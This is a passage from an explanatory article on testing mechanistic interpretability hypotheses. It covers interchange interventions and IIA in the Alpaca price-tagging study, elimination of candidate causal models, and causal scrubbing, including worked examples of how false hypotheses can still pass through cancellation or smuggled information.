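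Agreement under interchange interventions is only one way to define causal abstraction. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, unify several definitions and report no consensus on which definition suits which situation. Interchange interventions, unlike zero ablation, use only activations that the component actually produces on some input.

### Choosing pairs on which the rivals differ

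Suppose a second researcher thinks the same neurons carry the answer to the whole task, which the output then copies. This algorithm also solves the task on every input. After a swap, the first algorithm compares Y1 from the base with Y2 from the source, while the second outputs the source's answer.

| Base | Source | Prediction if the neurons carry Y2 | Prediction if they carry the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
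| AA BC | AA BC | no | no |
| AA BC | CC BB | yes | yes |
| AA BB | CC AB | no | no |
| AA BC | CA BB | yes | no |
| AA BB | AB AC | no | yes |

Only the last two rows are useful for distinguishing the two algorithms, because their predictions differ exactly when the first pair matches in one of the two inputs but not the other. A researcher can work this out from the two algorithms alone, before running any experiments on the network. For more complicated algorithms, a program can run both on many combinations of base and source inputs and keep those where the outputs differ.

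If the three objects are equally likely, the first pair matches a third of the time, so the rivals disagree on 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 of random combinations. If the network carries Y2 in those neurons, the first algorithm has an IIA of 100% and the second an IIA of 5/9, or about 56%. But if the tester uses only inputs whose first pair matches, both score 100%, no matter how many swaps the tester runs. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) calls such models equivalent with respect to a restricted set of interventions.

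Mixtures are more common and harder to notice. Suppose a tester makes 1,000 swaps, and the rivals agree on 900 of them. The network matches their shared prediction on 855 of the 900. On the 100 where they disagree, it matches the first algorithm 80 times and the second 20 times. The two IIAs are 93.5% and 87.5%, so both explanations look good and the first looks only slightly better. The scores are close because the 855 shared matches count toward both, even though the network matches the first algorithm four times as often as the second on the disputed swaps.

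The 900 swaps on which the two algorithms agree are still useful. If the network had matched the shared prediction on only 500 of them, that would have been evidence against both algorithms, and the disputed swaps might not have revealed the problem. When there are only two possible outputs, the network has to match one algorithm's prediction on every disputed swap, even if both algorithms are wrong about how it works.

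### The price-tagging study

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of rival algorithms in a general-purpose language model. They instructed Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions, to say yes if an item cost between two given amounts and no otherwise. All amounts were between $0.00 and $9.99, and Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time.

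The researchers wrote down four algorithms that each solve the task perfectly. Left Boundary computes whether the price is above the lower bound, then combines this with a check of the upper bound. Left and Right Boundary has a separate variable for each of the two checks. Mid-point Distance computes the middle of the bracket and checks whether the price is within half the bracket's width of it. Bracket Identity stores the bracket as a single variable and passes it to the output.

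The three algorithms disagree on the following swap. The base has a bracket of 2.00 to 6.00 and a price of 1.00, and the source has a bracket of 3.00 to 8.00 and a price of 5.00. Left Boundary predicts "yes", because it takes "above the lower bound" from the source and 1.00 is below the base's upper bound of 6.00. Mid-point Distance predicts "no", because the source's mid-point, 5.50, is 4.50 away from 1.00, which is more than 2.00, half the width of the base's bracket. Bracket Identity also predicts "no", because 1.00 is not between 3.00 and 8.00. If the source's price had been 2.00, all three would have predicted "no", and the swap would not have distinguished them.

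None of the algorithms specifies where in Alpaca its variable lies. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* calls the usual strategy "what-then-where", which means choosing the algorithm first and then searching the network for a place that behaves like its variable. To do this, Wu and colleagues trained an alignment map, a rotation of the model's activation vectors, at seven layers and many word positions, and reported the best result for each algorithm.

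| Algorithm | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left Boundary | 0.90 | about 0.50 | accepted |
| Left and Right Boundary | 0.86 | about 0.50 | accepted |
| Mid-point Distance | 0.70 | about 0.60 | rejected |
| Bracket Identity | 0.72 | about 0.60 | rejected |

The random rotations matter as a baseline because some swaps leave the correct answer unchanged, and such a swap counts as a success even if it does nothing. This happened more often for the two rejected algorithms, so the raw scores understate the gap between them and the accepted ones. If we rescale each score so that its random baseline is 0% and Alpaca's own accuracy of 0.85 is 100%, the accepted algorithms reach about 114% and 103%, and the rejected ones about 40% and 48%.

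Wu and colleagues also ran the search on an untrained network of the same kind, which can't do the task. It still found alignments with an IIA of up to 0.69, hardly better than the 0.66 from always giving the most frequent answer, so a score of around 0.7 is weak evidence here. The untrained network's alignments dropped to 0 in every robustness check, while Alpaca's held up. An alignment trained on one price bracket scored 0.95 on another, and the IIA was still 0.83 after the answers were changed from yes and no to "True" and "False".

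The four scores are good evidence that Alpaca represents something like a comparison with the bounds, but weaker evidence about which algorithm it uses, because they come from different interventions. Each algorithm had its own variable, swapped at its own best location. The two accepted algorithms also aren't really rivals, since one contains the other's variable. Left Boundary scored higher, but the researchers found that aligning two variables at once is harder, which slightly lowers the two-variable algorithm's score even if Alpaca represents both variables.

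Researchers have since used linear alignments like these on other tasks, such as factual recall and tracking which property belongs to which object. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which the variables located this way helped predict how a model would behave on altered versions of a task, such as one with the price in Turkish lira. This is a more demanding check than a high IIA on the original prompts.

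### Eliminating rivals one intervention at a time

The price-tagging study scored each algorithm. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from a full list of candidates and discards those that make a wrong prediction. The simplest version of the experiment uses images of three handwritten digits, each in red or green ink. A digit counts as large if it is 5 or more. The first digit is a pointer, which selects the left of the other two digits if it is small and the right if it is large. The network has to output 1 if the selected digit is large and 0 if it is small.

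In every image that the auditor observes, large digits are red and small digits are green. This is the problem of x1 and x2 again, since size and color never come apart. The networks make the rest easy. Each digit has its own small subnetwork that ends in a single unit, either on or off, and the output depends on these three units. A log of 5,000 images shows how each unit responds to small green digits and large red ones. Four explanations fit:

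| What the unit responds to | Small, green | Small, red | Large, green | Large, red |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Color | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Large and red | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Large or red | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With four possibilities for each of three units, there are 4^3 = 64 candidates. The procedure finds the smallest intervention for which any two surviving candidates predict different outputs, runs it on the network, and discards every candidate that predicted the wrong output. Changing one digit's size or color counts as 1 toward an intervention's total, and the radius is the highest total that the auditor allows for a single intervention. The procedure stops when no intervention within the radius separates the surviving candidates.

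In an image with a red 7 as the pointer, a green 2 on the left and a red 9 on the right, the 7 selects the 9, so the output is 1. Recoloring the 7 green tests what the pointer's unit responds to. If it responds to size, or to "large or red", it stays on and the output is still 1. If it responds to color, or to "large and red", it switches off, the pointer selects the 2, and the output becomes 0. Either result rules out half of the 64 candidates. Replacing the original 7 with a red 3 halves the remaining candidates and shows which property the pointer's unit responds to. Two similar edits to the 9 leave four candidates, which differ only in what the left digit's unit responds to.

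The left digit affects the output only when the pointer selects it, so testing its unit means changing the pointer and the left digit together. At radius 1, the procedure would have to stop with four different explanations that predict the same result for any one edit. At radius 2 it can usually finish, but not if the pointer unit responds to "large or red", because switching that unit off already takes two edits and changing the left digit would take a third.

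With edits to the images and a radius of 2, the procedure never needed more than six interventions. No procedure could guarantee fewer in general, since five yes-or-no results can distinguish at most 32 candidates. The procedure changed 8.6 variables in total on average, while random interventions with the same stopping rule changed 25.9. Most of the reduction comes from skipping interventions on which the remaining candidates agree, since choosing randomly among the interventions that separate them changed 11.3 variables. The rest comes from choosing the separating intervention that changes the fewest variables.

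Khanzadeh and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the worst-case error of an auditor who doesn't intervene. If two candidates fit the same log, the auditor reports the same explanation whichever of them is true. On any intervention where the candidates disagree, that explanation is wrong about at least one of them. Its error rates for the two candidates therefore add up to at least their rate of disagreement, so one error rate must be at least half that rate. The bound is highest for the two candidates that disagree most, which in the digit task disagree on about 72% of interventions of cost up to 2. Any explanation the auditor reports will therefore mispredict at least about 36% of these interventions, averaged over images, for some network consistent with the log. A longer log doesn't help, because small red digits and large green ones never appear in it.

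The 36% is a worst case for this task, and a particular explanation can do much better or worse on a particular network. The intended explanation was that the units respond to size. For networks trained only on images where color matched size, it mispredicted 52% of these interventions. Those networks had learned to use color, and they scored 100% on held-out images. For networks that had seen enough mismatched digits in training, the same explanation mispredicted about 1%.

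If the true explanation is among the initial candidates, the procedure never discards it, because its predictions are always correct. Once no permitted intervention can distinguish the remaining candidates, they all predict the same outputs as the true explanation for every intervention within the radius. The researchers checked this by running all the permitted interventions on the networks. In all 53,496 runs where one of the 64 candidates was true, every remaining candidate predicted every output correctly.

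### When the true algorithm isn't on the list

The guarantee depends entirely on that condition. To test what happens without it, Khanzadeh and colleagues built ten networks with a bypass. The pointer's unit still encodes the pointer's size, but the output doesn't depend on that unit and instead receives the pointer through a second subnetwork. All 64 candidates are therefore false, because in each of them the output depends on the unit.

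This does no harm as long as the auditor only edits images, because the procedure's conclusion that the pointer's color matters correctly predicts the output after every permitted edit. It causes errors when the auditor can also make interchange interventions on the units. Flipping the pointer's unit has no effect on these networks, but every candidate implies that it changes which digit the pointer selects. Since the candidates agree about this, the procedure never tests it. Instead, the procedure flips the unit to select the left digit, and the unchanged output leads to a false conclusion about the left digit's unit. At radius 2, the surviving candidates agreed at the end of every run, and every resulting certificate was wrong.

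After the procedure had stopped, the researchers tried up to twenty random permitted interventions that it hadn't used. These refuted 93% of the false certificates, or 69% in a harder version of the task with continuous shades of color. How well this works depends on how often the survivors are wrong. Twenty random interventions have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of finding an error if the survivors mispredict 10% of the permitted interventions, but only about an 18% chance if they mispredict 1%.

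Mistakes shared by both algorithms show up in the swaps on which they agree, though these swaps can't help a tester choose between them. The tester should use the disputed swaps to decide which algorithm is better, but also needs the agreed ones to find out whether that algorithm is any good.

Suppose a unit responds to "large or red", like the either-input network earlier, but the only candidate hypotheses are size and color. Small red digits then support color, and large green ones support size. If 70 of 100 test images show small red digits and 30 show large green ones, color wins by 70 to 30. With the proportions reversed, size wins by the same margin. Elimination does no better, because it stops after the first intervention and accepts whichever false hypothesis that intervention didn't rule out.

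The same thing could have happened with Alpaca. If Wu and colleagues had thought only of Mid-point Distance and Bracket Identity, Bracket Identity would have won by 0.72 to 0.70. They would probably have noticed that both scores were far below the model's accuracy, but not by comparing the scores with each other. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they can test only the algorithms they think of. They also say that even an IIA of 100% would identify a correct causal structure, but "perhaps not the only correct abstraction".

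The candidate algorithms for a language model almost never include the exact one it carries out. Left Boundary, the best of the four, failed to match Alpaca's output on a tenth of the swaps, so strict elimination would have discarded every candidate. Researchers can allow some mismatches, but then some false algorithms survive as well. They can also revise an algorithm to fit the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard consider a network that carries out a simple algorithm except for a mistake on one input, and a rival algorithm that includes the mistake. The rival matches the network perfectly and so has the higher IIA. They suggest that the simpler algorithm may still explain more, for instance if it better predicts what the network will do on new inputs. IIA on the original inputs doesn't measure that advantage, and researchers can keep raising an algorithm's IIA by adding exceptions to it.

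## Causal scrubbing step by step

A mechanistic hypothesis usually makes claims about several components and the connections between them. A researcher can check these claims one at a time with interchange interventions, but then has to decide how to combine the results. Chan and colleagues designed causal scrubbing to test the whole hypothesis at once and return a single number.

Interchange interventions often use swaps that the algorithm predicts will change the output, whereas causal scrubbing uses only swaps that should leave the behavior intact. In every run, it makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis permits. It then measures the network's loss, which rises as the network's predictions get worse. If the hypothesis is right, the loss should stay the same.

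### The three parts of a hypothesis

To run the test, a researcher has to write the hypothesis as three objects:

- G, a graph of the network's computation
- I, the interpretation, which is a graph whose nodes compute things that people can understand, such as whether a number is above 3
- c, a correspondence that assigns every node of I to a node of G, and every arrow of I to an arrow of G

Any node of G without a counterpart in I is unimportant under the hypothesis.

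The researcher may rewrite G as long as the new version gives the same output on every input in the dataset. For example, the researcher can write a layer's output as a sum with one term for each attention head, and make a claim about a single head. The researcher can also replace an activation a with b + (a − b), where b is the value a theory predicts. The sum is still a, but the researcher can now claim that b matters and that the error, a − b, does not. Chan and colleagues found such rewrites very useful in practice, but they also call them one of the method's biggest theoretical problems, partly because nobody knows how to combine two hypotheses that rewrite the same network in incompatible ways.

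### Scrubbing one input

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) explains the algorithm with a small network. Each input consists of three numbers, x1, x2 and x3, and a true-or-false label. Components A, B and C read the numbers. Component D reads A, B and C and predicts the label. The hypothesis is that A computes whether x1 is above 3, B computes whether x2 is above 3, and D computes whether at least one of those two numbers is above 3, while C and x3 are unimportant.

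This hypothesis permits two kinds of swap. The first replaces an activation with its value on an equivalent input, one that gives the matching node of I the same value. For example, we can replace A's activation on (5, 6, 7) with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because x1 is above 3 in both. The second replaces anything unimportant with its value on any input. The unimportant values are C's activation, x2 and x3 where they enter A, and x1 and x3 where they enter B.

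The algorithm combines both kinds of swap by working backward from the output. Suppose it starts from a reference input of (5, 6, 7) with the label "true". It keeps the label and then draws a new input for each value that it needs:

| Value needed | Condition on the new input | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D | x1 or x2 is above 3, as in the reference input | (8, 0, 4) |
| A | x1 is above 3, as in D's input | (9, 1, 2) |
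| B | x2 is not above 3, as in D's input | (2, 3, 8) |
| C | none | (1, 9, 2) |
| x2 and x3 where they enter A | none | (0, 2, 8) |
| x1 and x3 where they enter B | none | (4, 0, 1) |

A takes x1 from its own input and the other two numbers from the random one, so it runs on (9, 2, 8). In the same way, B runs on (4, 3, 1). C runs on (1, 9, 2). D then combines the three results, and the algorithm compares D's prediction with the original label. None of the numbers in the reference input has reached the network, but if the hypothesis is right, D should still predict "true".

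The swaps build on each other. x2 was 6 in the reference input, but B received a 3. The hypothesis permits this because D's new input, (8, 0, 4), satisfies "x1 or x2 is above 3" through x1 alone. If D actually required both numbers to be above 3, the intact network would predict "true" on (5, 6, 7) and the scrubbed network would predict "false". The algorithm repeats this for many reference inputs and averages the losses, so errors like this one raise the scrubbed loss.

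Each component's unimportant inputs all come from the same random input. In the table, A receives both x2 and x3 from (0, 2, 8). If the algorithm sampled them separately, the result would depend on how finely the researcher had divided the graph, since a layer can be a single node or one node for each head.

### What the swaps preserve

In an ordinary run A, B and C all receive the same input, but in the scrubbed run they received different ones. Chan and colleagues describe this by redrawing the network as a tree, with a separate copy of the input for every path to the output. They prove that scrubbing samples these copies from the maximum-entropy joint distribution, meaning the most random one in which each node of the interpretation still receives every combination of values as often as it does in ordinary runs.

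The constraint holds because drawing an equivalent input doesn't change how often each input occurs. Suppose x1, x2 and x3 are digits from 0 to 9 and all 1,000 combinations are equally likely. In 840 of them, x1 or x2 is above 3. The reference input is one of these with probability 840/1,000, and the algorithm then draws each of the 840 with probability 1/840. Each one therefore still has probability 1/1,000. The same argument works at every later step.

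To prove that the distribution has maximum entropy, Chan and colleagues go through the tree one node at a time, from the output back to the inputs. Let X be the inputs to a node, Y the node's value, and Z the values on the other branches at that stage. Because X determines Y,

H(X, Z) = H(Y, Z) + H(X) − H(Y) − MI(X; Z | Y)

Here H is entropy, and MI(X; Z | Y) is the information X and Z give about each other once Y is known. The constraint fixes H(X) and H(Y), and the previous step made H(Y, Z) as large as possible. The last term can't be negative, and scrubbing makes it zero because the algorithm uses only Y to draw X.

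The scrubbed network can therefore rely only on the correlations that the hypothesis specifies. This makes the test easier to pass with a vaguer hypothesis, so a score is informative only when we also know how specific the hypothesis is. Suppose the interpretation has a single node, which represents the whole network and computes the right label. We can then swap the network's outputs only between inputs with the same label, so the average loss can't change, and the hypothesis gets a perfect score without explaining anything.

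The algorithm uses the interpretation only to sort inputs into equivalence classes, groups of inputs that give a node the same value. It never compares a node's value with the network's activation. Under a rival hypothesis, D might compute whether *neither* number is above 3. That hypothesis sorts the inputs into the same two groups, so it permits the same swaps and gets the same score, even though it assigns D the opposite value on every input. Redwood Research acknowledges that the test checks a weaker claim than the one the researcher makes.

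Perfectly correlated features cause a similar problem. Suppose a researcher claims that component b drives the output of the earlier network, whose inputs x1 and x2 always agree, and that component a is unimportant. Scrubbing then randomizes the value of component a. If 0 and 1 are equally common, the output is wrong half of the time, so the test correctly identifies component a as the one that matters. But the wrong claim that component a carries x2 would get a perfect score, because any two inputs with the same x2 also have the same x1. The test could expose this mistake only if the hypothesis specified whether component a reads x1 or x2.

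A claim can also go untested because the dataset contains no suitable input to swap in. Redwood Research gives the example of a text with a particular first name at three positions and a particular surname at three others. If no other text has the same names at those positions, the algorithm can only replace the text with itself.

### Loss recovered

Chan and colleagues convert the scrubbed loss into a percentage:

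loss recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − intact loss)

The shuffled loss is the loss after randomly reassigning the correct labels among the inputs. It corresponds to the hypothesis that the network's output is unrelated to its input. If the shuffled loss is 10, the intact loss is 4 and the scrubbed loss is 7, the loss recovered is (10 − 7)/(10 − 4), or 50%.

Loss recovered exceeds 100% when the scrubbed network has a lower loss than the intact one, which can happen when scrubbing breaks a harmful correlation. Suppose two components each add an error of +1 or −1 to the output, and the two errors always have the same sign. The total error is then +2 or −2, so the squared error is 4. If scrubbing draws the two errors from different inputs, they cancel half of the time, and the average squared error falls to 2. With a shuffled loss of 10, loss recovered is (10 − 2)/(10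 − 4), or about 133%. Loss recovered is negative when the scrubbed loss is higher than the shuffled loss.

A good explanation should therefore score close to 100%, and a higher score isn't always better. Chan and colleagues warn that the score isn't very meaningful as a fraction and is mainly useful for comparing losses.

### The parenthesis checker

The team first applied the method to a three-layer network that classifies sequences of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. They had already studied this network by other means and thought it ran two checks, reading from right to left. The nesting depth rises by 1 at each closing parenthesis and falls by 1 at each opening one. The depth must end at 0 (the count check) and never go below 0 (the depth check).

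The hypothesis assigned the count check to heads 1.0 and 2.0 and the depth check to head 2.1. The first number gives the layer and the second the head, both counted from 0. The team then added claims about where these heads get their information:

| Hypothesis | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 do the count check, head 2.1 the depth check | 88% | 88% |
| The same, but 1.0 and 2.0 also check that the sequence starts with "(" | 93% | 91% |
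| Adds how 1.0 and 2.0 get their information | 88% | 87% |
| Adds how 2.1 gets its information instead | 84% | 88% |
| Adds both | 72% | 82% |

The first two rows compare rival accounts of the same heads. The accounts differ on sequences such as ")(()", which has equal numbers of both symbols but starts with the wrong one. The second account lowered the scrubbed loss from 0.52 to 0.30, with standard errors of 0.04 and 0.03, so it clearly did better on the test. But Chan and colleagues point out that they would not have known from the 88% alone that the first account needed correcting. The two accounts agree on most sequences, so the wrong one also scored well.

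The percentages are also less impressive than they look. The intact network is almost always right and very confident, so shuffling the labels makes it confidently wrong on 39% of sequences and raises the loss to 4.30. About 26% of the sequences were balanced. A network that ignored its input and always put the chance of balance at 26% would have a loss of about 0.57, or 87% on this scale, which is about the same as the first hypothesis. Accuracy separates the two better, because that network would be right 74% of the time by always answering "unbalanced", while the scrubbed network was right 88% of the time.

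Scores fell as the team added detail to the hypothesis, because every new claim permits more swaps. The full hypothesis combined up to 51 different inputs in one run. Head 2.1 was affected most, because under the hypothesis it checks each position separately, and a sign of imbalance at any one position is enough to produce an "unbalanced" output. If each of 40 inputs had a 2% chance of introducing a stray sign of imbalance not covered by the hypothesis, a balanced sequence would have a 1 − 0.98^40, or about 55%, chance of receiving at least one. A low score can therefore come from a small error repeated across many inputs, and the scrubbed network did classify many balanced sequences as unbalanced.

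The team's first account of how head 2.1 gets its information scored only 77%. An earlier head, 0.0, attends mostly to the current position and those to its right, but it also attends a little to positions on the left, which the team had assumed it did not. Correcting for this raised the score to 84%, as shown in the table.

Starting again from the 77% version, Chan and colleagues also divided the information at each position into parts and drew each part from a different input. This permits more swaps, so the score should have stayed the same or fallen. Instead it rose to 81% with two parts and 84% with four, because mixing several inputs diluted the stray signs of imbalance. They concluded that the improvement wasn't legitimate, although the score was as good as the one from the real correction.

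### Induction in a two-layer model

The other application tested the standard account of induction heads in a language model with two layers of eight attention heads each. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position to determine where to attend, then copies a value from there. In the simple version of this account, the query and the value each come only from the word at their own position, and the key comes from a first-layer head that copies in the previous word. In the earlier "Harry Potter" example, the query at the second "Harry" matches the key at "Potter" because the word before "Potter" was "Harry".

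These experiments used a different scale. The team set 0% at 0.213, the model's loss when they gave the two induction heads an unrelated text and left the rest of the model alone. They set 100% at 0.160, the intact model's loss. The percentages therefore measure how much of the induction heads' contribution an account explains, so we can't compare them with the percentages for the parenthesis checker.

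| Account | Query only | Key only | Value only | All together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Lets the query and key use the last three words | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Treats three first-layer heads as attending only to the current word | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The simple account is therefore badly incomplete for this model, mainly in its description of the query. Where the heads attend depends on more than the current word. For instance, they may respond more strongly when two words in a row match an earlier passage. A researcher who tested only the value would have found 90% and might have accepted the whole account.

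The last row uses the b + (a − b) rewrite. Three first-layer heads often attend to earlier copies of the current word, such as every "Democratic" in an article. First-layer heads take only the words themselves as input, so attending to an earlier copy produces the same output as attending to the current word. The team split each head's output into two parts, what the head would produce if it attended only to the current word and an error, and claimed that the error was unimportant. The query's score of 97% supports this claim.

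Leaving these three heads and the previous-word head unscrubbed gave a higher total, 91%, but that hypothesis was less specific about how they work. The team preferred the more specific one, at 86%. They later reached 89% by adding a rule for when the previous-word head attends elsewhere, for example after certain quotation marks.

The 35% and the 86% are slightly different kinds of evidence, because the team wrote down the simple account in advance but made the later changes after seeing how earlier versions had scored. They also tested only on texts ending in words for which induction tends to help. Few people may have believed the simple account literally. When the team described the experiment to some of the researchers behind the earlier paper on induction heads and asked them to guess the score, they were roughly right.

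### Twenty-four orders of addition

Nobody knew the full mechanism in either application, so it was impossible to check whether better explanations got better scores. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (March 2023) tested this on a graph with a known mechanism. The graph adds four random digits in a fixed order, ((x0 + x1) + x2) + x3. The researchers wrote 24 hypotheses, one for each order in which the graph might add the digits, and scored them by average squared error. The intact graph has an error of 0, and shuffling the labels raises it to 68.2.

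All 24 hypotheses predict the correct total on every input, so ordinary outputs can't distinguish them, but they predict different partial sums. On the input 4, 9, 6, 1, the graph first computes 4 + 9 = 13. Under the reverse order, the first partial sum would be 1 + 6 = 7. The reverse-order hypothesis therefore permits swapping in the first partial sum from the input 2, 0, 3, 4, whose last two digits also add up to 7. But the graph's actual first partial sum on that input is 2 + 0 = 2, so this swap alone changes the total from 20 to 2 + 6 + 1 = 9.

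Exchanging x0 and x1 left the scrubbed loss at about zero, which is correct because both orders produce the same partial sums. Other reorderings raised the loss, and the increase was larger when more of the partial sums were wrong. Causal scrubbing therefore ranked these explanations sensibly. But the graph was tiny and made no errors of its own, and the researchers tested every possible order instead of searching for wrong hypotheses that would pass, which they did find for other graphs.

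### Later assessments

A few months after the method appeared, Buck Shlegeris, one of its developers, wrote in a comment on Redwood Research's article that his biggest regret was having thought he could interpret the scores. A score of 95% would have inclined him to accept an explanation as basically correct. With lower scores, he couldn't tell whether an explanation was mostly right but missing minor factors, or too incomplete to be useful. He suggested using the score to search for explanations, then judging them by whether they help with some other task, such as finding inputs on which the network fails.

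In a later review under the same article, Shlegeris still considered loss recovered by far the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers. He thought the main contribution was the negative results, which led the team to stop working on interpretability a few months later. He thought few others had adopted the method because it is fairly annoying to implement, it makes explanations look bad, and the field pays little attention to checking them. He also doubted that anyone had produced, or would ever produce, a very faithful explanation of a network beyond toy size.

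One researcher agreed in a reply that low scores had discouraged people, but listed several successful uses. The researcher had checked earlier explanations of small networks that do modular arithmetic, and those held up quite well. Two other researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to a pair of interpretability puzzles. Shlegeris accepted that there had been some uses. All of these networks were small, so the examples don't contradict his doubts about larger ones.

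Another reply asked whether Shlegeris's pessimism also applied to circuits with unlabeled components. A third commenter answered that Shlegeris had meant explanations that people can fully understand, and had no strong opinion about unlabeled circuits.

Other commenters on the article suggested that the test may be too strict, and one worried that it sets the bar too high for calling something a real circuit. Redwood Research itself describes an inconsistency between permitting a swap only if two inputs give a node exactly the same value and accepting hypotheses with imperfect scores. If a component tracks a continuous quantity such as length, the natural test would swap inputs of nearly equal length, which the standard algorithm does not allow. The team experimented with a version that permits such swaps with varying probabilities, but hadn't settled how to combine two hypotheses in it.

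The computation required is another obstacle, because the algorithm follows every path from the output back to the input separately, and the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation. Detailed explanations of large networks therefore take the most computation to test.

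## How false hypotheses pass causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing compares the average loss of the intact network with that of the scrubbed network. The two can be equal because the swaps do no damage, which is what the tester hopes to find. But they can also be equal because the swaps make some predictions worse and others better by the same total amount, or because no swap disturbs what the hypothesis gets wrong.

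### Cancellation

The researchers who tested the 24 orders of addition also built two simple examples of false hypotheses that pass. In one, the network should output the exclusive or (XOR) of two input bits, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. It instead outputs the first bit. The false hypothesis is that it outputs the second bit.

Under this hypothesis, the algorithm can replace an input with any other that has the same second bit. For example, it replaces 01 with 11 half the time and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

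| Input | Correct answer | Intact output | Intact error | Scrubbed output | Average scrubbed error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 |

The error rises on two inputs and falls on the other two, so the average stays at 0.5. The researchers measured 0.51 over 10,000 samples and attributed the difference to sampling noise. The hypothesis is wrong about the network's procedure and also predicts the wrong output on 01 and 10.

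This example is extreme because the network does no better than chance. Shuffling the labels also gives a loss of 0.5, so even the claim that the output is unrelated to the input would pass. The researchers describe the result as 100% loss recovered, but the formula gives zero divided by zero.

In their other example, the network is much better than chance. The input is three digits followed by either 1 or −1, and the correct answer is the sum of all four numbers. The network computes the sum but always adds 2 too many. The false hypothesis is that it ignores the last number, so scrubbing draws that number at random. For inputs that start with 4, 9, 6, there are four equally likely cases:

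| Last number | Correct answer | Last number after the swap | Scrubbed output | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 1 | 22 | 2 |
| 1 | 20 | −1 | 20 | 0 |
| −1 | 18 | −1 | 20 | 2 |
| −1 | 18 | 1 | 22 | 4 |

The scrubbed network's average error is 2, the same as the intact network's. Shuffling the labels gives an average error of 6, so the loss recovered is (6 − 2)/(6 − 2), or 100%.

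This works only because the network makes mistakes. Without the extra 2, the intact error would be 0 and scrubbing would raise it to 1. It also depends on the error measure. Average squared error would rise from 4 to 6, although loss recovered would still be about 96% because the last number contributes so little to the sum.

If a loss can't go below zero, a swap can't improve a prediction by more than that prediction's intact loss. Cancellation can therefore hide at most as much damage as the network's average intact loss. The parenthesis checker had an intact loss of 0.0003, so cancellation could hide almost no damage there. A language model's intact loss is much higher, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. To exploit cancellation, someone would choose a behavior that the network performs imperfectly, then look for a component whose variation pushes the errors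 in both directions. Comparing the losses input by input would expose both of the examples above.

Causal scrubbing also leaves out swaps that should change the network's output if the hypothesis is true, and such a swap would help here. The second-bit hypothesis predicts that changing 00 to 01 will change the output, but the output stays the same. A commenter on Redwood Research's article suggested adding swaps of this kind. The reply was that this might be a good idea, but that they could put the network into states far from its normal ones, where even a correct hypothesis might fail.

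### Smuggled information

A hypothesis sorts inputs into groups, and the researcher can define those groups with any function of the input, including one the network can't compute. If the groups contain information about the correct answers, the swaps can supply the network with information it doesn't compute itself.

The XOR network shows this on a small scale. Suppose someone claims that it outputs 1 whenever at least one bit is 1. This groups 01, 10 and 11 together and leaves 00 by itself. The network outputs 1 on two of the three inputs in the group, so after scrubbing the average error is 1/3 on 01 and 10, 2/3 on 11 and 0 on 00. The false hypothesis therefore lowers the overall average error from 1/2 to 1/3.

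Chan and colleagues describe a more dramatic case, a guessing game about hashes. A hash function turns a number into a string of bits that look random to anyone who doesn't compute it. The network receives a number and a mode, easy or hard, and is asked for the last bit of the number's hash. It can answer 0, 1 or "I don't know". Both modes are equally common.

| Mode | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
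| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Hard | 10 | −20 | 0 |

These are rewards, so higher is better. A network that can't compute hashes should guess in easy mode, where a guess scores (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 on average. In hard mode a guess scores (10 − 20)/2 = −5 on average, so the network should say "I don't know", which scores 0. Its average score across the two modes is then (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25.

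The false hypothesis is that the network outputs its guess in easy mode and the *correct answer* in hard mode. Scrubbing replaces each input with a random input for which this hypothesis predicts the same output. If 0 and 1 are equally common among both the answers and the guesses, half of the replacements come from each mode.

When the answer to a hard question is 1, the replacement is another hard question half of the time, and the network outputs "I don't know" and scores 0. The other half of the time, the replacement is an easy question on which the network guesses 1. That guess is then scored as the answer to the original question, where it is correct and scores 10. Hard questions therefore average 5. On easy questions, the network outputs its original guess half of the time and "I don't know" otherwise, so their average drops from 0.5 to 0.25. The scrubbed score is (5 + 0.25)/2 = 2.625,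 more than ten times the intact score.

A tester who accepts any score at least as good as the intact one would pass this hypothesis, but one who requires the two scores to be close would reject it. An adversary can pass the stricter test too by smuggling in less information. Suppose the new hypothesis is that the network answers every hard question and gets 41 out of 60 right, with the mistakes spread evenly over the two bits. After scrubbing, an answer to a hard question is then worth (41 × 10 − 19 × 20)/60 = 0.5. The network still gives one only half of the time, so hard questions are worth 0.25. Easy questions are also worth 0.25, so the average is exactly 0.25. This matches the intact network's score, even though the intact network never answers a hard question.

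The adversary needs the answers to the hard questions to write this hypothesis, but anyone with the labels has them. A person reading it would probably ask how the network could get two thirds of the hashes right. Chan and colleagues say that researchers acting in good faith would never propose most of their counterexamples and that reviewers would easily spot them. But a program that searches for high-scoring hypotheses could propose such hypotheses, and they may be too complicated for anyone to notice the problem.

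### Errors drawn separately

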